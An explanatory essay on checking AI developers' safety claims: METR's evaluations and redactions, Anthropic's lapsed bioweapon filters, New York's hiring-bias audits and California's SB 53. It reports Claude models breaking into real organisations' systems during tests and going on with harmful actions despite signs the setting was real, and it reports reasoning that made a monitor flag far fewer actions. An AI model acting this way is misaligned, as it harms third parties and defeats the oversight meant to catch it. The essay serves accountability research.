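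However, the statement covers only what METR saw. If Anthropic had discarded a bad test result before METR arrived, METR could still truthfully report that no redaction mattered. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had a similar worry about the August report, in which Anthropic disclosed several of its own mistakes. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he viewed the report positively only on the condition that Anthropic had not silently left out the worst, which a statement about redactions cannot establish.

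The "no redactions" statement may also cover a different document from the one a reader has in mind. Anthropic removed nothing from the review of 20 October, but it had withheld examples from the risk report under review, and those examples changed METR's view of the monitoring.

METR reports whether a redaction affected its own conclusions, but readers may have other questions. A regulator deciding whether to inspect Anthropic's monitoring, for example, might care about a passage that made no difference to METR's overall rating. In its Frontier Risk Report, METR called the decision to flag a redaction a subjective judgement. Companies had removed several interesting details that supported the report's main claims, but METR did not consider them important enough to mention individually. METR also admitted that wanting to keep good relations with the companies had affected which redactions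 it challenged.

METR calls a statement "qualified" when it reports an important redaction, much as auditors call an opinion "qualified" when it states an exception. A qualified statement is worse news than a clean one but often more useful. Reading the November statement does not amount to checking METR's estimate independently.

### Companies that could leave unnoticed

The Frontier Risk Report was METR's pilot study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The assessment ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and answered questions about how it used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided what non-public information METR could disclose before METR wrote the public report.

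The companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR considered a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy and made minor edits in response to their comments. But the companies could redact or anonymise information about themselves. Until they approved the release of any non-public information, they could also leave the study without anyone outside knowing, which METR calls *silent exit*.

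Silent exit can distort the results even if everything in the published report is true. Suppose six companies join a study and the evaluator finds serious problems at three of them. Two of those three read their private reports and leave. The public report then shows serious problems at one of four companies, although the evaluator found them at half of the companies that joined. A developer who runs a test many times and publishes only the best score creates a similar distortion, but here the missing results are those of whole companies.

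Readers can't tell how many companies started, so METR's findings about the four that remained are a poor basis for conclusions about other companies, though they are no less accurate for those four. Readers also can't assume that a missing company had something to hide, because it might have left over the staff time required or never joined.

The right to leave can also affect companies that stay, since an evaluator that wants to finish its study has a reason to be tactful. METR disclosed that it offered silent exit partly because it depends on good working relationships with the companies, and that it tried not to invite comparisons between them on capabilities or safety. It also left out some unflattering claims that it judged neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its assessment. Omitting such claims is reasonable, but readers have to trust METR's judgment about which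 ones met that description. METR stood by its conclusions and recommended clearer disclosure standards for future assessments.

Publishing the list of participants at the start would solve most of the problem with the sample, but some companies might refuse to join a study they could not quietly leave. METR's compromise seems defensible for a first attempt at a voluntary study. It would be much harder to defend if governments or customers began to treat such reports as surveys of the whole industry.

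### Anthropic's case for redaction

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) explained that the company could not share everything relevant to its safety work, because some of the information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, was commercially sensitive. Anthropic's solution was to give outside evaluators deep access and have them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions.

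Anthropic gave a more specific reason for the November redactions, saying the missing details could speed up other AI developers. This argument is serious because, if AI development is already dangerously fast, helping rivals move faster would make the problem worse. But the same redactions protect Anthropic's lead over those rivals, and an outsider cannot tell which motive led to a particular cut. According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

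The October announcement also changed the terms for evaluators. Anthropic had started to give a METR team access similar to that of its own employees. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic supplied the six evaluators with equipment and workspace but can require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, explains that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. This improves on the terms of the 20 October review, which METR had agreed to before the announcement, because a company that can only redact cannot stop the evaluator from reporting a problem and telling readers that some evidence is missing.

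Better access does not make METR independent, and some critics doubt that it is. In September, SE Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was too small and too close to Anthropic to be a meaningful check. Some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and METR shares a research centre with some of those employees. METR also accepts free use of the companies' models, which is worth a lot of money. Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time. METR disclosed that one member of the November team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

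METR's record in 2026 is some evidence against the harshest version of this criticism. It found the February section inadequate, criticised the August report's case on misalignment, and thought that Anthropic might have crossed its own threshold. An evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic would be unlikely to have published those findings. But METR accepted Anthropic's overall risk rating in all three reviews, and readers who suspect that friendship influenced those judgements cannot check them against the evidence that the public has not seen.

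A second reviewer with access to the same evidence could check METR's work. After the November assessment, Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons committee on business and science, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, replied in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White refused to give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information, citing commercial sensitivity and the risk of speeding up other developers. White accepted that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work, and described the matter as a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. Both are good reasons not to publish the material, but much weaker reasons not to show it to a second evaluator under the same duty of confidentiality as METR.

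## When the developer's own records were wrong: two Anthropic disclosures

Even a second evaluator with all of METR's access would reach false conclusions if Anthropic's records were wrong. Anthropic disclosed two such errors in the summer of 2026. A safeguard against biological weapons had been missing from one large set of conversations for eleven months, and a search of the company's test records had failed to find a serious incident. Nobody has shown that anyone lied in either case, and the people who supplied the false information seem to have believed it.

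### The missing filters

In May 2025 Anthropic began releasing models with *classifiers*, filters meant to stop a model from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Anthropic announced that these filters monitored users' inputs and the model's answers in real time and blocked a narrow class of weapons-related content. In an account of its safeguards, it also said that it let some users work with models whose output the filters did not restrict. A careful reader would have known there were exceptions, but would probably have imagined a short list of approved customers.

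Until April 2026, the filters did not run on any traffic through Anthropic's human-feedback platforms, where people hired through outside vendors talk to models and rate their answers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which quotes the August risk report, about 50,000 people had this unfiltered access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Most of them could hold open-ended conversations. The vendors vetted these workers, and Anthropic admitted that someone planning an attack could probably have got a job with a vendor, for instance as a *red-teamer*, a person paid to try to make the model misbehave.

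The cause was a software flag intended only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the logging, so Anthropic had no list of suspicious conversations and had to go back to the raw transcripts. Because the filters had never run on this traffic, there was also no sudden drop in alarms to notice.

The Next Web does not report how Anthropic found the gap, but it describes a separate failure on the same platforms, discovered through an outside tip in April 2026. A few contractors had used models outside their assigned work, and for about two weeks they could access Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the biological filters.

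To find out whether anyone had exploited the larger gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything people had typed during the eleven months. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and 378 came from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations with both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

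This is reasonable evidence, but it is weakest for the riskiest group, the red-teaming transcripts. Anthropic thought an attacker might have used a red-teaming job as cover, but staff read only 30 of those 378 transcripts. They found nothing troubling, which is compatible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, with about 34 troubling transcripts among the 378. The result also depends on Sonnet 5 having flagged the right conversations.

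Anthropic had not considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk in its February risk report, which it published while the gap was open. In August the company revised its February rating from "very low" to "low". The fact that the filters were not running was therefore a decisive input, even though the review found no harm. Anthropic also said the discovery made it more likely that there were "other, similar issues unknown to us".

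### From three incidents to four

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a sealed test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own cybersecurity tests for similar incidents. In these tests, a model attacks a practice target, and Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access.

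Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, reports three incidents in which Claude reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Anthropic found them, across six runs, in a review of 141,006 test runs. The earliest dated from April. The instructions were wrong because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the test environment, and neither company knew that the machines were online. Anthropic had managed to contact two of the three affected organisations, and neither organisation had noticed anything.

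Casar, a member of the US Congress, questioned Anthropic in August and considered the reply insufficient. On 2 September, Casar wrote to ask the company which models, tests and dates the 141,006 runs covered, and whether it could now affirm that there were no other incidents (Casar, 2026).

A week later Anthropic disclosed that it had missed one. In January 2026, before any of the other three, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had caused a fourth incident. The July review had relied on an "agentic search", in which an AI agent looks through the records, because there were so many transcripts and the company wanted to disclose quickly. The agent had missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. Anthropic found them in August while assembling records for METR's independent investigation of the incidents.

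Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many as in July. They included many tests unrelated to cybersecurity and records from model training. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

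Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes further episodes in which Claude did things it should not have done, such as submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Some involved US government agency websites. Anthropic considered these cases significantly less severe and reported minimal real-world impact.

### Where the two cases failed

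Each disclosure involved more than one kind of failure.

| Question | Missing filters | Test incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | The filters did not run on the feedback platforms | The July search skipped relevant transcripts |
| Identity | Contractors used models without the safeguards described in public | Tests described as sealed were online |
| Accuracy | The February risk rating was too low | The three incidents were real, but Anthropic misjudged why Claude acted as it did |
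| Completeness | The February report omitted the platforms | The July count omitted an incident |
| Adequacy | Filters can fail even where they run | Transcripts alone may not show what a model believed |

Incompleteness is the most important of these failures, because Anthropic worked from a list with missing items in both cases. The February report assessed only the channels Anthropic had thought of, and the July count covered only the transcripts the agent had found. An outsider could have checked every item on either list without discovering what was missing.

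A complete list would not have prevented the mistake about Claude's motives. In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude's written reasoning kept calling the real internet a simulation. In September it withdrew that explanation. Researchers had restarted Claude Mythos 5 from points partway through its incident and edited the evidence it saw. The model continued with harmful actions even when the edits made it clearer that the setting was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had been interpreting the evidence in ways that justified continuing, and that the company should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude wrote.

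The same written reasoning also made one of Anthropic's safeguards less effective. The August risk report had described a system for monitoring what models do inside the company. When researchers tried part of that system on the Mythos 5 incident, it flagged about 1 per cent of the model's actions with the reasoning included and about 50 per cent with it removed.

### Which outside checks would have worked

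A signed statement would probably have caught neither error. A manager who certified in February that the filters covered all traffic, or in July that there had been three incidents, would most likely have believed it. The threat of legal penalties might have prompted the manager to check with colleagues first, but they would probably have given the same wrong answer.

How much a document review could have caught depends on which documents the reviewer saw. In February, a review of only Anthropic's internal report, like the later one by Jurkovic and colleagues, could easily have missed a channel that the report left out. A reviewer who asked for a list of every setting that disabled the filters, and the accounts using each one, would have had a much better chance of finding it. In the cybersecurity tests, comparing Anthropic's instructions to Claude with the network settings of Irregular's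 machines would have exposed the contradiction, but not how many incidents had followed.

A small sample of live traffic could have exposed the missing filters. If the feedback platforms carried 1 per cent of all conversations, a random sample of 300 would include at least one from them about 95 per cent of the time, and an inspector could then ask for proof that a filter had run on it. But the sample would have to come from all of Anthropic's traffic. An inspector who drew only on customers' conversations, or on the filters' own logs, would find nothing wrong however many conversations they read.

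Sampling is much less useful for rare events. Only six of the 141,006 runs were involved in the first three incidents, so a random 1 per cent sample would have had about a 6 per cent chance of including any of them. For a 90 per cent chance, an inspector would have had to read almost a third of the runs. Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but had generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts afterwards. Trying to load a public web page from inside each test environment would have been an easier way to find the open connection. Anthropic now asks its partners to verify before every evaluation that the environment is sealed.

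A full inventory of channels and test records would have had the best chance of catching both errors, but only if someone compiled it independently of Anthropic's existing lists. For the filters, an auditor could have started with the vendors' invoices, since a company that pays for the work of 50,000 people has a record of it in its accounts, even if the staff who write its risk reports have overlooked that work. For the tests, the auditor could have asked Irregular how many runs its environments had hosted and compared that figure with the number Anthropic had searched.

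Anthropic discovered the second error through something like an inventory. It found the missing transcripts while preparing records for METR, so the outside investigation was useful before METR had reported anything. Someone handing over records has to be able to explain what they include and what is missing, whereas someone searching them for incidents can find three alarming ones and think the search is finished.

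However, the benefit depends on the developer's good faith. A developer that wanted to conceal the fourth incident could have left the same transcripts out of the collection, and METR might not have known to ask for them. METR's agreement with Anthropic offers some protection by giving METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allowing employees to share confidential information.

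### How much credit Anthropic deserves

The favourable reading is that Anthropic's checks on itself worked. The company found its first three incidents within a day of starting to look and published them within about a week. The two organisations it reached had noticed nothing, so the public might otherwise never have heard about those incidents. Anthropic then corrected both its count and its explanation. It also lowered its opinion of its own February report. The Next Web notes that no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Mowshowitz had expected mistakes at least as bad as those in the August report, but had not expected Anthropic to disclose them all.

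Some of the incompleteness also came from publishing early. If Anthropic had waited until September, it could have given the right number, but other developers would have had less time to check their own tests.

The less favourable reading is that false inputs lasted a long time and that Anthropic needed help to find some of them. The filters were missing for eleven months, and readers of the February report learned of the gap about four months after it closed. The January incident went unnoticed for about seven months. OpenAI's disclosure prompted the first search of the test records, and the preparations for METR showed that the search was incomplete. Casar wrote that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggested its own systems would ever have caught the first three incidents.

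Mowshowitz, who complained that such mistakes "often stick around so long", quotes two more from the August report. Filters that should have kept certain transcripts out of Claude's training data had been misconfigured for several generations of models without anyone noticing. The other mistake concerned the accidental training on Claude's reasoning that Redwood Research criticised. More than once, Anthropic believed it had fixed almost all the faults that caused this training, then found more.

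The two readings are compatible, because one is mainly about candour and the other about detection. The disclosures are good evidence that Anthropic will report at least some embarrassing mistakes once it finds them, although outsiders cannot see any that it decided not to report. They are much weaker evidence that it finds mistakes promptly, which matters more to someone relying on a safety report today. A company that makes one such mistake a year and takes eleven months to find each one will have an average of about 0.9 undiscovered mistakes at any time, even if it discloses every mistake it finds. If it finds each one within a month, the average falls to less than 0.1.

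## Bias audits of hiring software in New York City

Missing records can also distort a legally required audit by an outside firm. Under New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021*, employers may not use certain automated tools to screen job applicants, or staff seeking promotion, unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The law took effect in July 2023 and was the first of its kind in the world. Employers must arrange the audit, although most lease the software from a vendor.

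### What the auditor calculates

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law and wrote the detailed audit method. Under DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), the auditor calculates each group's *selection rate*, the share of its applicants that the tool moves forward. The auditor then divides each group's rate by the highest selection rate among the groups to get its *impact ratio*. These ratios are calculated by sex, by race and ethnicity, and for combinations such as Hispanic women.

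Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply for a job, and the tool selects 60 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 30 and 20 per cent, so the impact ratio for women is 0.20 ÷ 0.30, or about 0.67. If the auditor's file is missing the records of 60 rejected women, the women's rate becomes 40 out of 140, or 28.6 per cent, and the ratio rises to 0.95. Both calculations are correct for the records supplied, even though the tool's decisions are the same in each case.

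Local Law 144 requires disclosure but sets no pass mark. US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the *four-fifths rule*, but the city did not adopt it. DCWP's examples include a "culture fit" score that gives Asian women a ratio of 0.33. An employer with that result could publish it and keep using the tool without violating Local Law 144, though it might violate other discrimination laws.

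The employer must post a summary on its website with the date of the audit, the source of the data, and the number of applicants, selection rate and impact ratio for each group. It must also state how many people the auditor left out because their sex or race was unknown.

### Where the records come from

Auditors must normally use *historical data*, meaning records of the tool's real decisions. In one of DCWP's examples, the vendor collects these records from several employers and gives them to the auditor. An employer may rely on such a pooled audit if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool. If there are too few real records for a meaningful result, the auditor may use *test data*, which can be invented.

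The auditor may not work for the employer or vendor or have a financial interest in either. This removes some reasons to distort the result but gives the auditor no extra access to records. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules largely let the auditor decide how to get access and what evidence to collect. An audit may also leave out particular periods if the summary discloses this.

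In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. About three quarters of the reports used historical data, but readers often could not tell how much of it came from the employer that posted the report. Reports from JetBlue, Pfizer and two other companies appeared to share some underlying results. A job applicant reading one of these reports might learn very little about how that employer used the tool.

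One audit used a random number generator to produce the applicants' scores. With enough random scores, every group's impact ratio will be close to 1, however biased the real tool is.

Even good records can give a misleading ratio if the tool scores applicants. The auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, but employers choose their own cut-offs. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, but 16 of the top 20 applicants are men. The official ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20, it interviews 4 per cent of the women and 16 per cent of the men, a ratio of 0.25.

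The most common gap arose innocently, because many applicants do not state their sex or race. Gerchick and colleagues found that 83 per cent of audits lacked this information for some applicants, and several lacked it for more people than they included. The published count of unknowns at least lets a reader work out how wrong a ratio could be. If the 60 rejected women in the example had left their sex blank, the summary would report 60 unknowns. The women's ratio would be 0.67 if all 60 were rejected women and 1.67 if all 60 were selected women, so a reader could conclude very little from the published 0.95.

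Gerchick and colleagues used limits of this kind and found that 70 per cent of the ratios they could examine might have been below 0.8. They acknowledged that the worst case is unlikely. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of sex and race as the others, the figure fell to 28 per cent. But if someone had deleted the 60 women's records, the summary would show no unknowns, and a reader would have no reason to calculate any limits.

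### Choosing which records to release

Someone who wanted to hide a bias could carefully choose which records to leave out. In *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling*, Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara (2019) studied an organisation that publishes a sample of its past decisions so that outsiders can test them for bias. New York requires less disclosure than this, and the public there sees only totals. The organisation chooses which records to release but does not falsify any.

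The crude method is to sort the records into selected men, rejected men, selected women and rejected women, then choose how many to keep from each group so that the result looks fair. But dropping 60 rejected women cuts women's share of the file to 41 per cent, which would look odd to anyone who knew that half the applicants were women. The employer could avoid this by also dropping 60 men, 18 selected and 42 rejected.

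| Records in the file | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women | Women's share of file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 400 | 60 of 200 | 40 of 200 | 0.67 | 50% |
| Without 60 rejected women | 60 of 200 | 40 of 140 | 0.95 | 41% |
| Also without 60 men | 42 of 140 | 40 of 140 | 0.95 | 50% |

Other details, such as the applicants' ages, might still look wrong. Fukuchi and colleagues therefore wrote a program that picks records from each pile to make the sample resemble the full set as closely as possible. It measures the resemblance by *Wasserstein distance*, roughly the least amount of shifting needed to turn one distribution into the other. The program takes seconds to run on a few thousand records.

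One test of the program used an invented lender with 1,000 applicants. The lender approved people in one group if their income was above 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, and people in the other group if it was above 0.3, so the approval rates were about 50 and 70 per cent. The program chose 200 records in which the gap was less than 10 percentage points, compared with 20 among all applicants. It can reduce the gap by swapping applicants just below a cut-off for applicants just above it, or the reverse, which hardly changes the spread of incomes.

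The researchers then gave a detector data on 200 other people from the same population, along with the claim that only income mattered. When the program's target was 60 per cent approval in both groups, the detector's statistical tests flagged the sample about 5 per cent of the time, no more often than for an honest sample. The program also succeeded with real records from COMPAS, software that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend.

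Fukuchi and colleagues supported this with a theorem. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the detector receives an honest sample or a chosen one. The detector's *advantage* is |P(correct guess) − ½|, so a detector with no advantage is only guessing. The theorem puts an upper limit on the advantage of a detector that knows the true distribution exactly and uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard way to compare distributions. The smaller the Wasserstein distance, the lower the limit. The researchers inferred that any realistic detector would do even worse, but this goes beyond the proof, which covers only one kind of test.

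Detection becomes possible when outsiders have evidence not selected by the publisher. An independent sample of the population, or prior knowledge of typical ages or postcodes, is often enough to expose the crude method. The careful method can escape detection in that comparison, as the lender experiment showed, but the detector in that experiment did not have the lender's decisions about the people in the detector's own sample. With those decisions, it could have estimated the two approval rates directly.

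A researcher could survey a random sample of applicants and ask whether the employer had selected them, so the results would not depend on which records the employer chose. If the employer selected 30 per cent of one sex and 20 per cent of the other, answers from about 290 men and 290 women would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

A complete release also works if someone can confirm that it is complete. Florida's open-records law made the whole COMPAS dataset public, and the news organisation ProPublica used it to show that the scores were biased against black defendants. A simple count would also help, since a job site that had forwarded 400 applications could show that the third file in the table, which has 280 records, is incomplete. A cryptographic proof that the ratio came from a committed file would not reveal the missing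 records, because the employer could commit to the shortened file.

### What employers posted

An employer can also post no audit at all. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators searched for audits in the law's first months, as job seekers would. Of the 391 employers they checked, 18 had posted an audit report and 13 had posted the required notice telling applicants about the tool.

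Employers with no published audit were not necessarily breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two companies could therefore use identical software and have different duties, and each company judges for itself whether the law applies. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases in which an outsider finds no audit and can't tell whether one was required.

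Employers with bad results have the most to gain from deciding that the law does not apply to them. The maximum fine of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case could cost far more. This incentive may help explain why 96 per cent of the ratios in the early audits were above 0.8.

Gerchick and colleagues later found that 53 per cent of audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This need not mean a sharp deterioration, because an audit in DCWP's standard format contains 23 ratios. If each had an independent 4 per cent chance of being below 0.8, about 61 per cent of audits would contain at least one such ratio.

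### How the city enforced the law

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), DCWP examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases in the same audits. DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

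These companies had all published something, so neither review could show how many others should have done so. Complaints were not much help either, because 75 per cent of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's information line never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, published by a firm that conducts these bias audits, reports that one test caller was told to complain to the employer. DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it would be unlikely to see such evidence if most complaints never reached it.

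DCWP agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to monitor the annual deadline and to use interviews, demonstrations of the tools and reviews of system documents. It declined to create a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints. Wright and colleagues had written that the law gave DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative, but Timko and Schmidt report that the law allows proactive enforcement, which DCWP rarely used.

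The agency has become more ambitious in 2026. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff, a new research division and a commissioner, Sam Levine, with a reputation for aggressive enforcement. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. A better-staffed agency should find more missing audits, but it will find applicants left out of an audit only if it compares the auditor's file with the employer's own records or another source.

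### The value of a flawed audit

Even a flawed audit puts on record a dated claim that others can later hold the employer or auditor to account for. An employer that publishes nothing gives critics much less evidence. The New York findings partly support this defence of the law. The Comptroller's staff could find 17 potential violations because the companies had published their audits. Gerchick and colleagues found selection rates that did not match the applicant numbers in the same table, an error that any reader could check with simple arithmetic.

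But published audits can be lost, because the city keeps no central collection and some employers or auditors replaced each old audit with the new one at the same web address. One report disappeared before Gerchick and colleagues could verify the data they had taken from it. About 3 per cent of audits did not identify the auditor, and 86 per cent omitted the legally required date when the employer first used the tool.

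Employers, especially those with the worst ratios, may also avoid publishing because they could be held to account. A record has little effect if nobody acts on it. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law when they wrote. After the Comptroller's review, DCWP would not commit to fully investigating the 17 potential violations, though it said it might look at some of them.

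Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers register each audit with the enforcing agency and keep old versions public. This would stop an employer from quietly replacing an unfavorable summary. An investigator would still need the original applications, or a count of them from another source, to discover that 60 rejected women were missing from the data.

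## Compliance statements under laws for the most capable AI models

California's SB 53 requires large developers of the most capable AI models to write, publish and follow their own safety rules, but it doesn't require an audit like New York's. Developers can face a penalty for misleading the public about whether they followed their rules. The legislature passed SB 53 in September 2025, and the law took effect in January 2026. Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12* (2025), a copy of the section containing most of these duties, lists no later amendment.

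The law applies to *frontier models*, general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The law addresses catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also be a type listed in the law, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control.

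### What goes to the public and what goes only to the state

A large developer must publish a *framework* that describes, among other things, how it sets danger thresholds, what it does when a model reaches one, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects its weights. The law does not set the thresholds. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called this a "very light-touch approach" that sets no particular standards for the disclosures. A developer could set its threshold at 20 dangerous tasks out of 100, or at 50. It could later raise the threshold if it published the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

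When a large developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish a report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. The developer sets out in its own framework which modifications are substantial enough to require a new report.

California's Office of Emergency Services receives two kinds of documents that are not published and are exempt from the state's public records law. Large developers send it summaries of their assessments of the risk from using models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days of discovering it, or tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From 2027 the office will publish an anonymised annual summary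 of the incidents.

The law defines an incident narrowly. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would probably count only if the model had deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. An official could therefore receive every report the law requires and still not know about much of what had gone wrong.

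Developers may redact what they publish for the reasons already mentioned, such as protecting trade secrets and public safety, or to comply with another law. They must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years. Unlike METR's voluntary redaction statements, this description is legally required, but the developer writes it itself and no outsider has to confirm it. Developers do not automatically have to send the unredacted copy to the state.

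A developer may not need to redact much, because the law requires only summaries, which don't mark where information was left out or list what is missing. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report for a coding model, describes its section on cybersecurity safeguards as a public summary of an internal report. OpenAI left out details it considered unsuitable for publication, such as information that could help attackers.

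| Provision of SB 53 | Who sees the information | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Published framework | Public | Adequacy, because anyone can criticise the rule |
| Report on each new model | Public | Execution and accuracy, in the developer's summary |
| New report after a substantial modification | Public | Identity, by the developer's own test |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Office of Emergency Services | Completeness, for models not yet on sale |
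| Incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | Completeness, for the most serious incidents |
| Description of redactions | Public | Completeness, where a published document has a gap |
| Ban on misleading statements | Attorney General, after an investigation | All five, if the developer made a statement about them |
| Whistleblower protection | Attorney General, federal authorities, managers | Whichever ones the employee knows about |

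### False statements and the people who could expose them

SB 53 bans developers from making "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. It also bans large developers from making such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. A statement that is true but incomplete can be misleading. The ban does not apply to statements that were reasonable under the circumstances and made in good faith.

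The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. The penalty clause names only large developers, although the ban on false statements about risk also covers smaller ones. According to the committee, late amendments cut the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exception.

The law also protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report information to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company if they have reasonable cause to believe it shows a violation, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the disclosure contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure.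 Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to each person who uses it, and share the reports with directors every quarter.

Other employees can still rely on California's general whistleblower law, but the amendments removed contractors from the new protection. This gap is significant because the people at Anthropic who used the models without biological filters for eleven months were mostly contractors.

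### Checking a statement that the model scored 12

Suppose the developer in the earlier example writes its limit of 20 dangerous tasks into its framework, reports its count of 12, and states that it has followed the framework.

A member of the public can check the arithmetic and see whether the developer claims to have used an outside evaluator. If the report describes the tasks, a specialist can argue that they are too easy. But the public cannot tell whether the developer left out an earlier run that scored 31.

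The state does not automatically receive much more. The Office of Emergency Services might notice that a summary about internal use gives a different impression of the same model, which would be a useful lead. The Attorney General can also subpoena records. But SB 53's five-year retention rule covers information that the developer redacted from a published document, so it does not require the developer to keep records of the run that scored 31 if that run never appeared in the document.

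An engineer who remembers that run is in the best position to expose it, because they could tell the Attorney General which file to ask for, which would make a subpoena much more effective. But an engineer who has accepted the team's explanation that the run was "unrepresentative" has no reason to report it.

If an honest grading error had hidden a true count of 22, the statement would be false, but the good-faith exception would probably protect the developer if its checks had been reasonable. Releasing the model could still be a violation, because SB 53 separately penalises a large developer that fails to comply with its framework, and the good-faith exception covers only statements. The outcome might depend on whether the framework limits what the model can do or only what it scores on the test.

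### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

A dispute of this kind arose within weeks of the law taking effect. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that this classification required special safeguards against the model acting deceptively or sabotaging research, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported the allegation and OpenAI's reply that it was confident it had complied.

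OpenAI argued that the Midas Project had misread the framework. In the system card, OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cybersecurity capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous.

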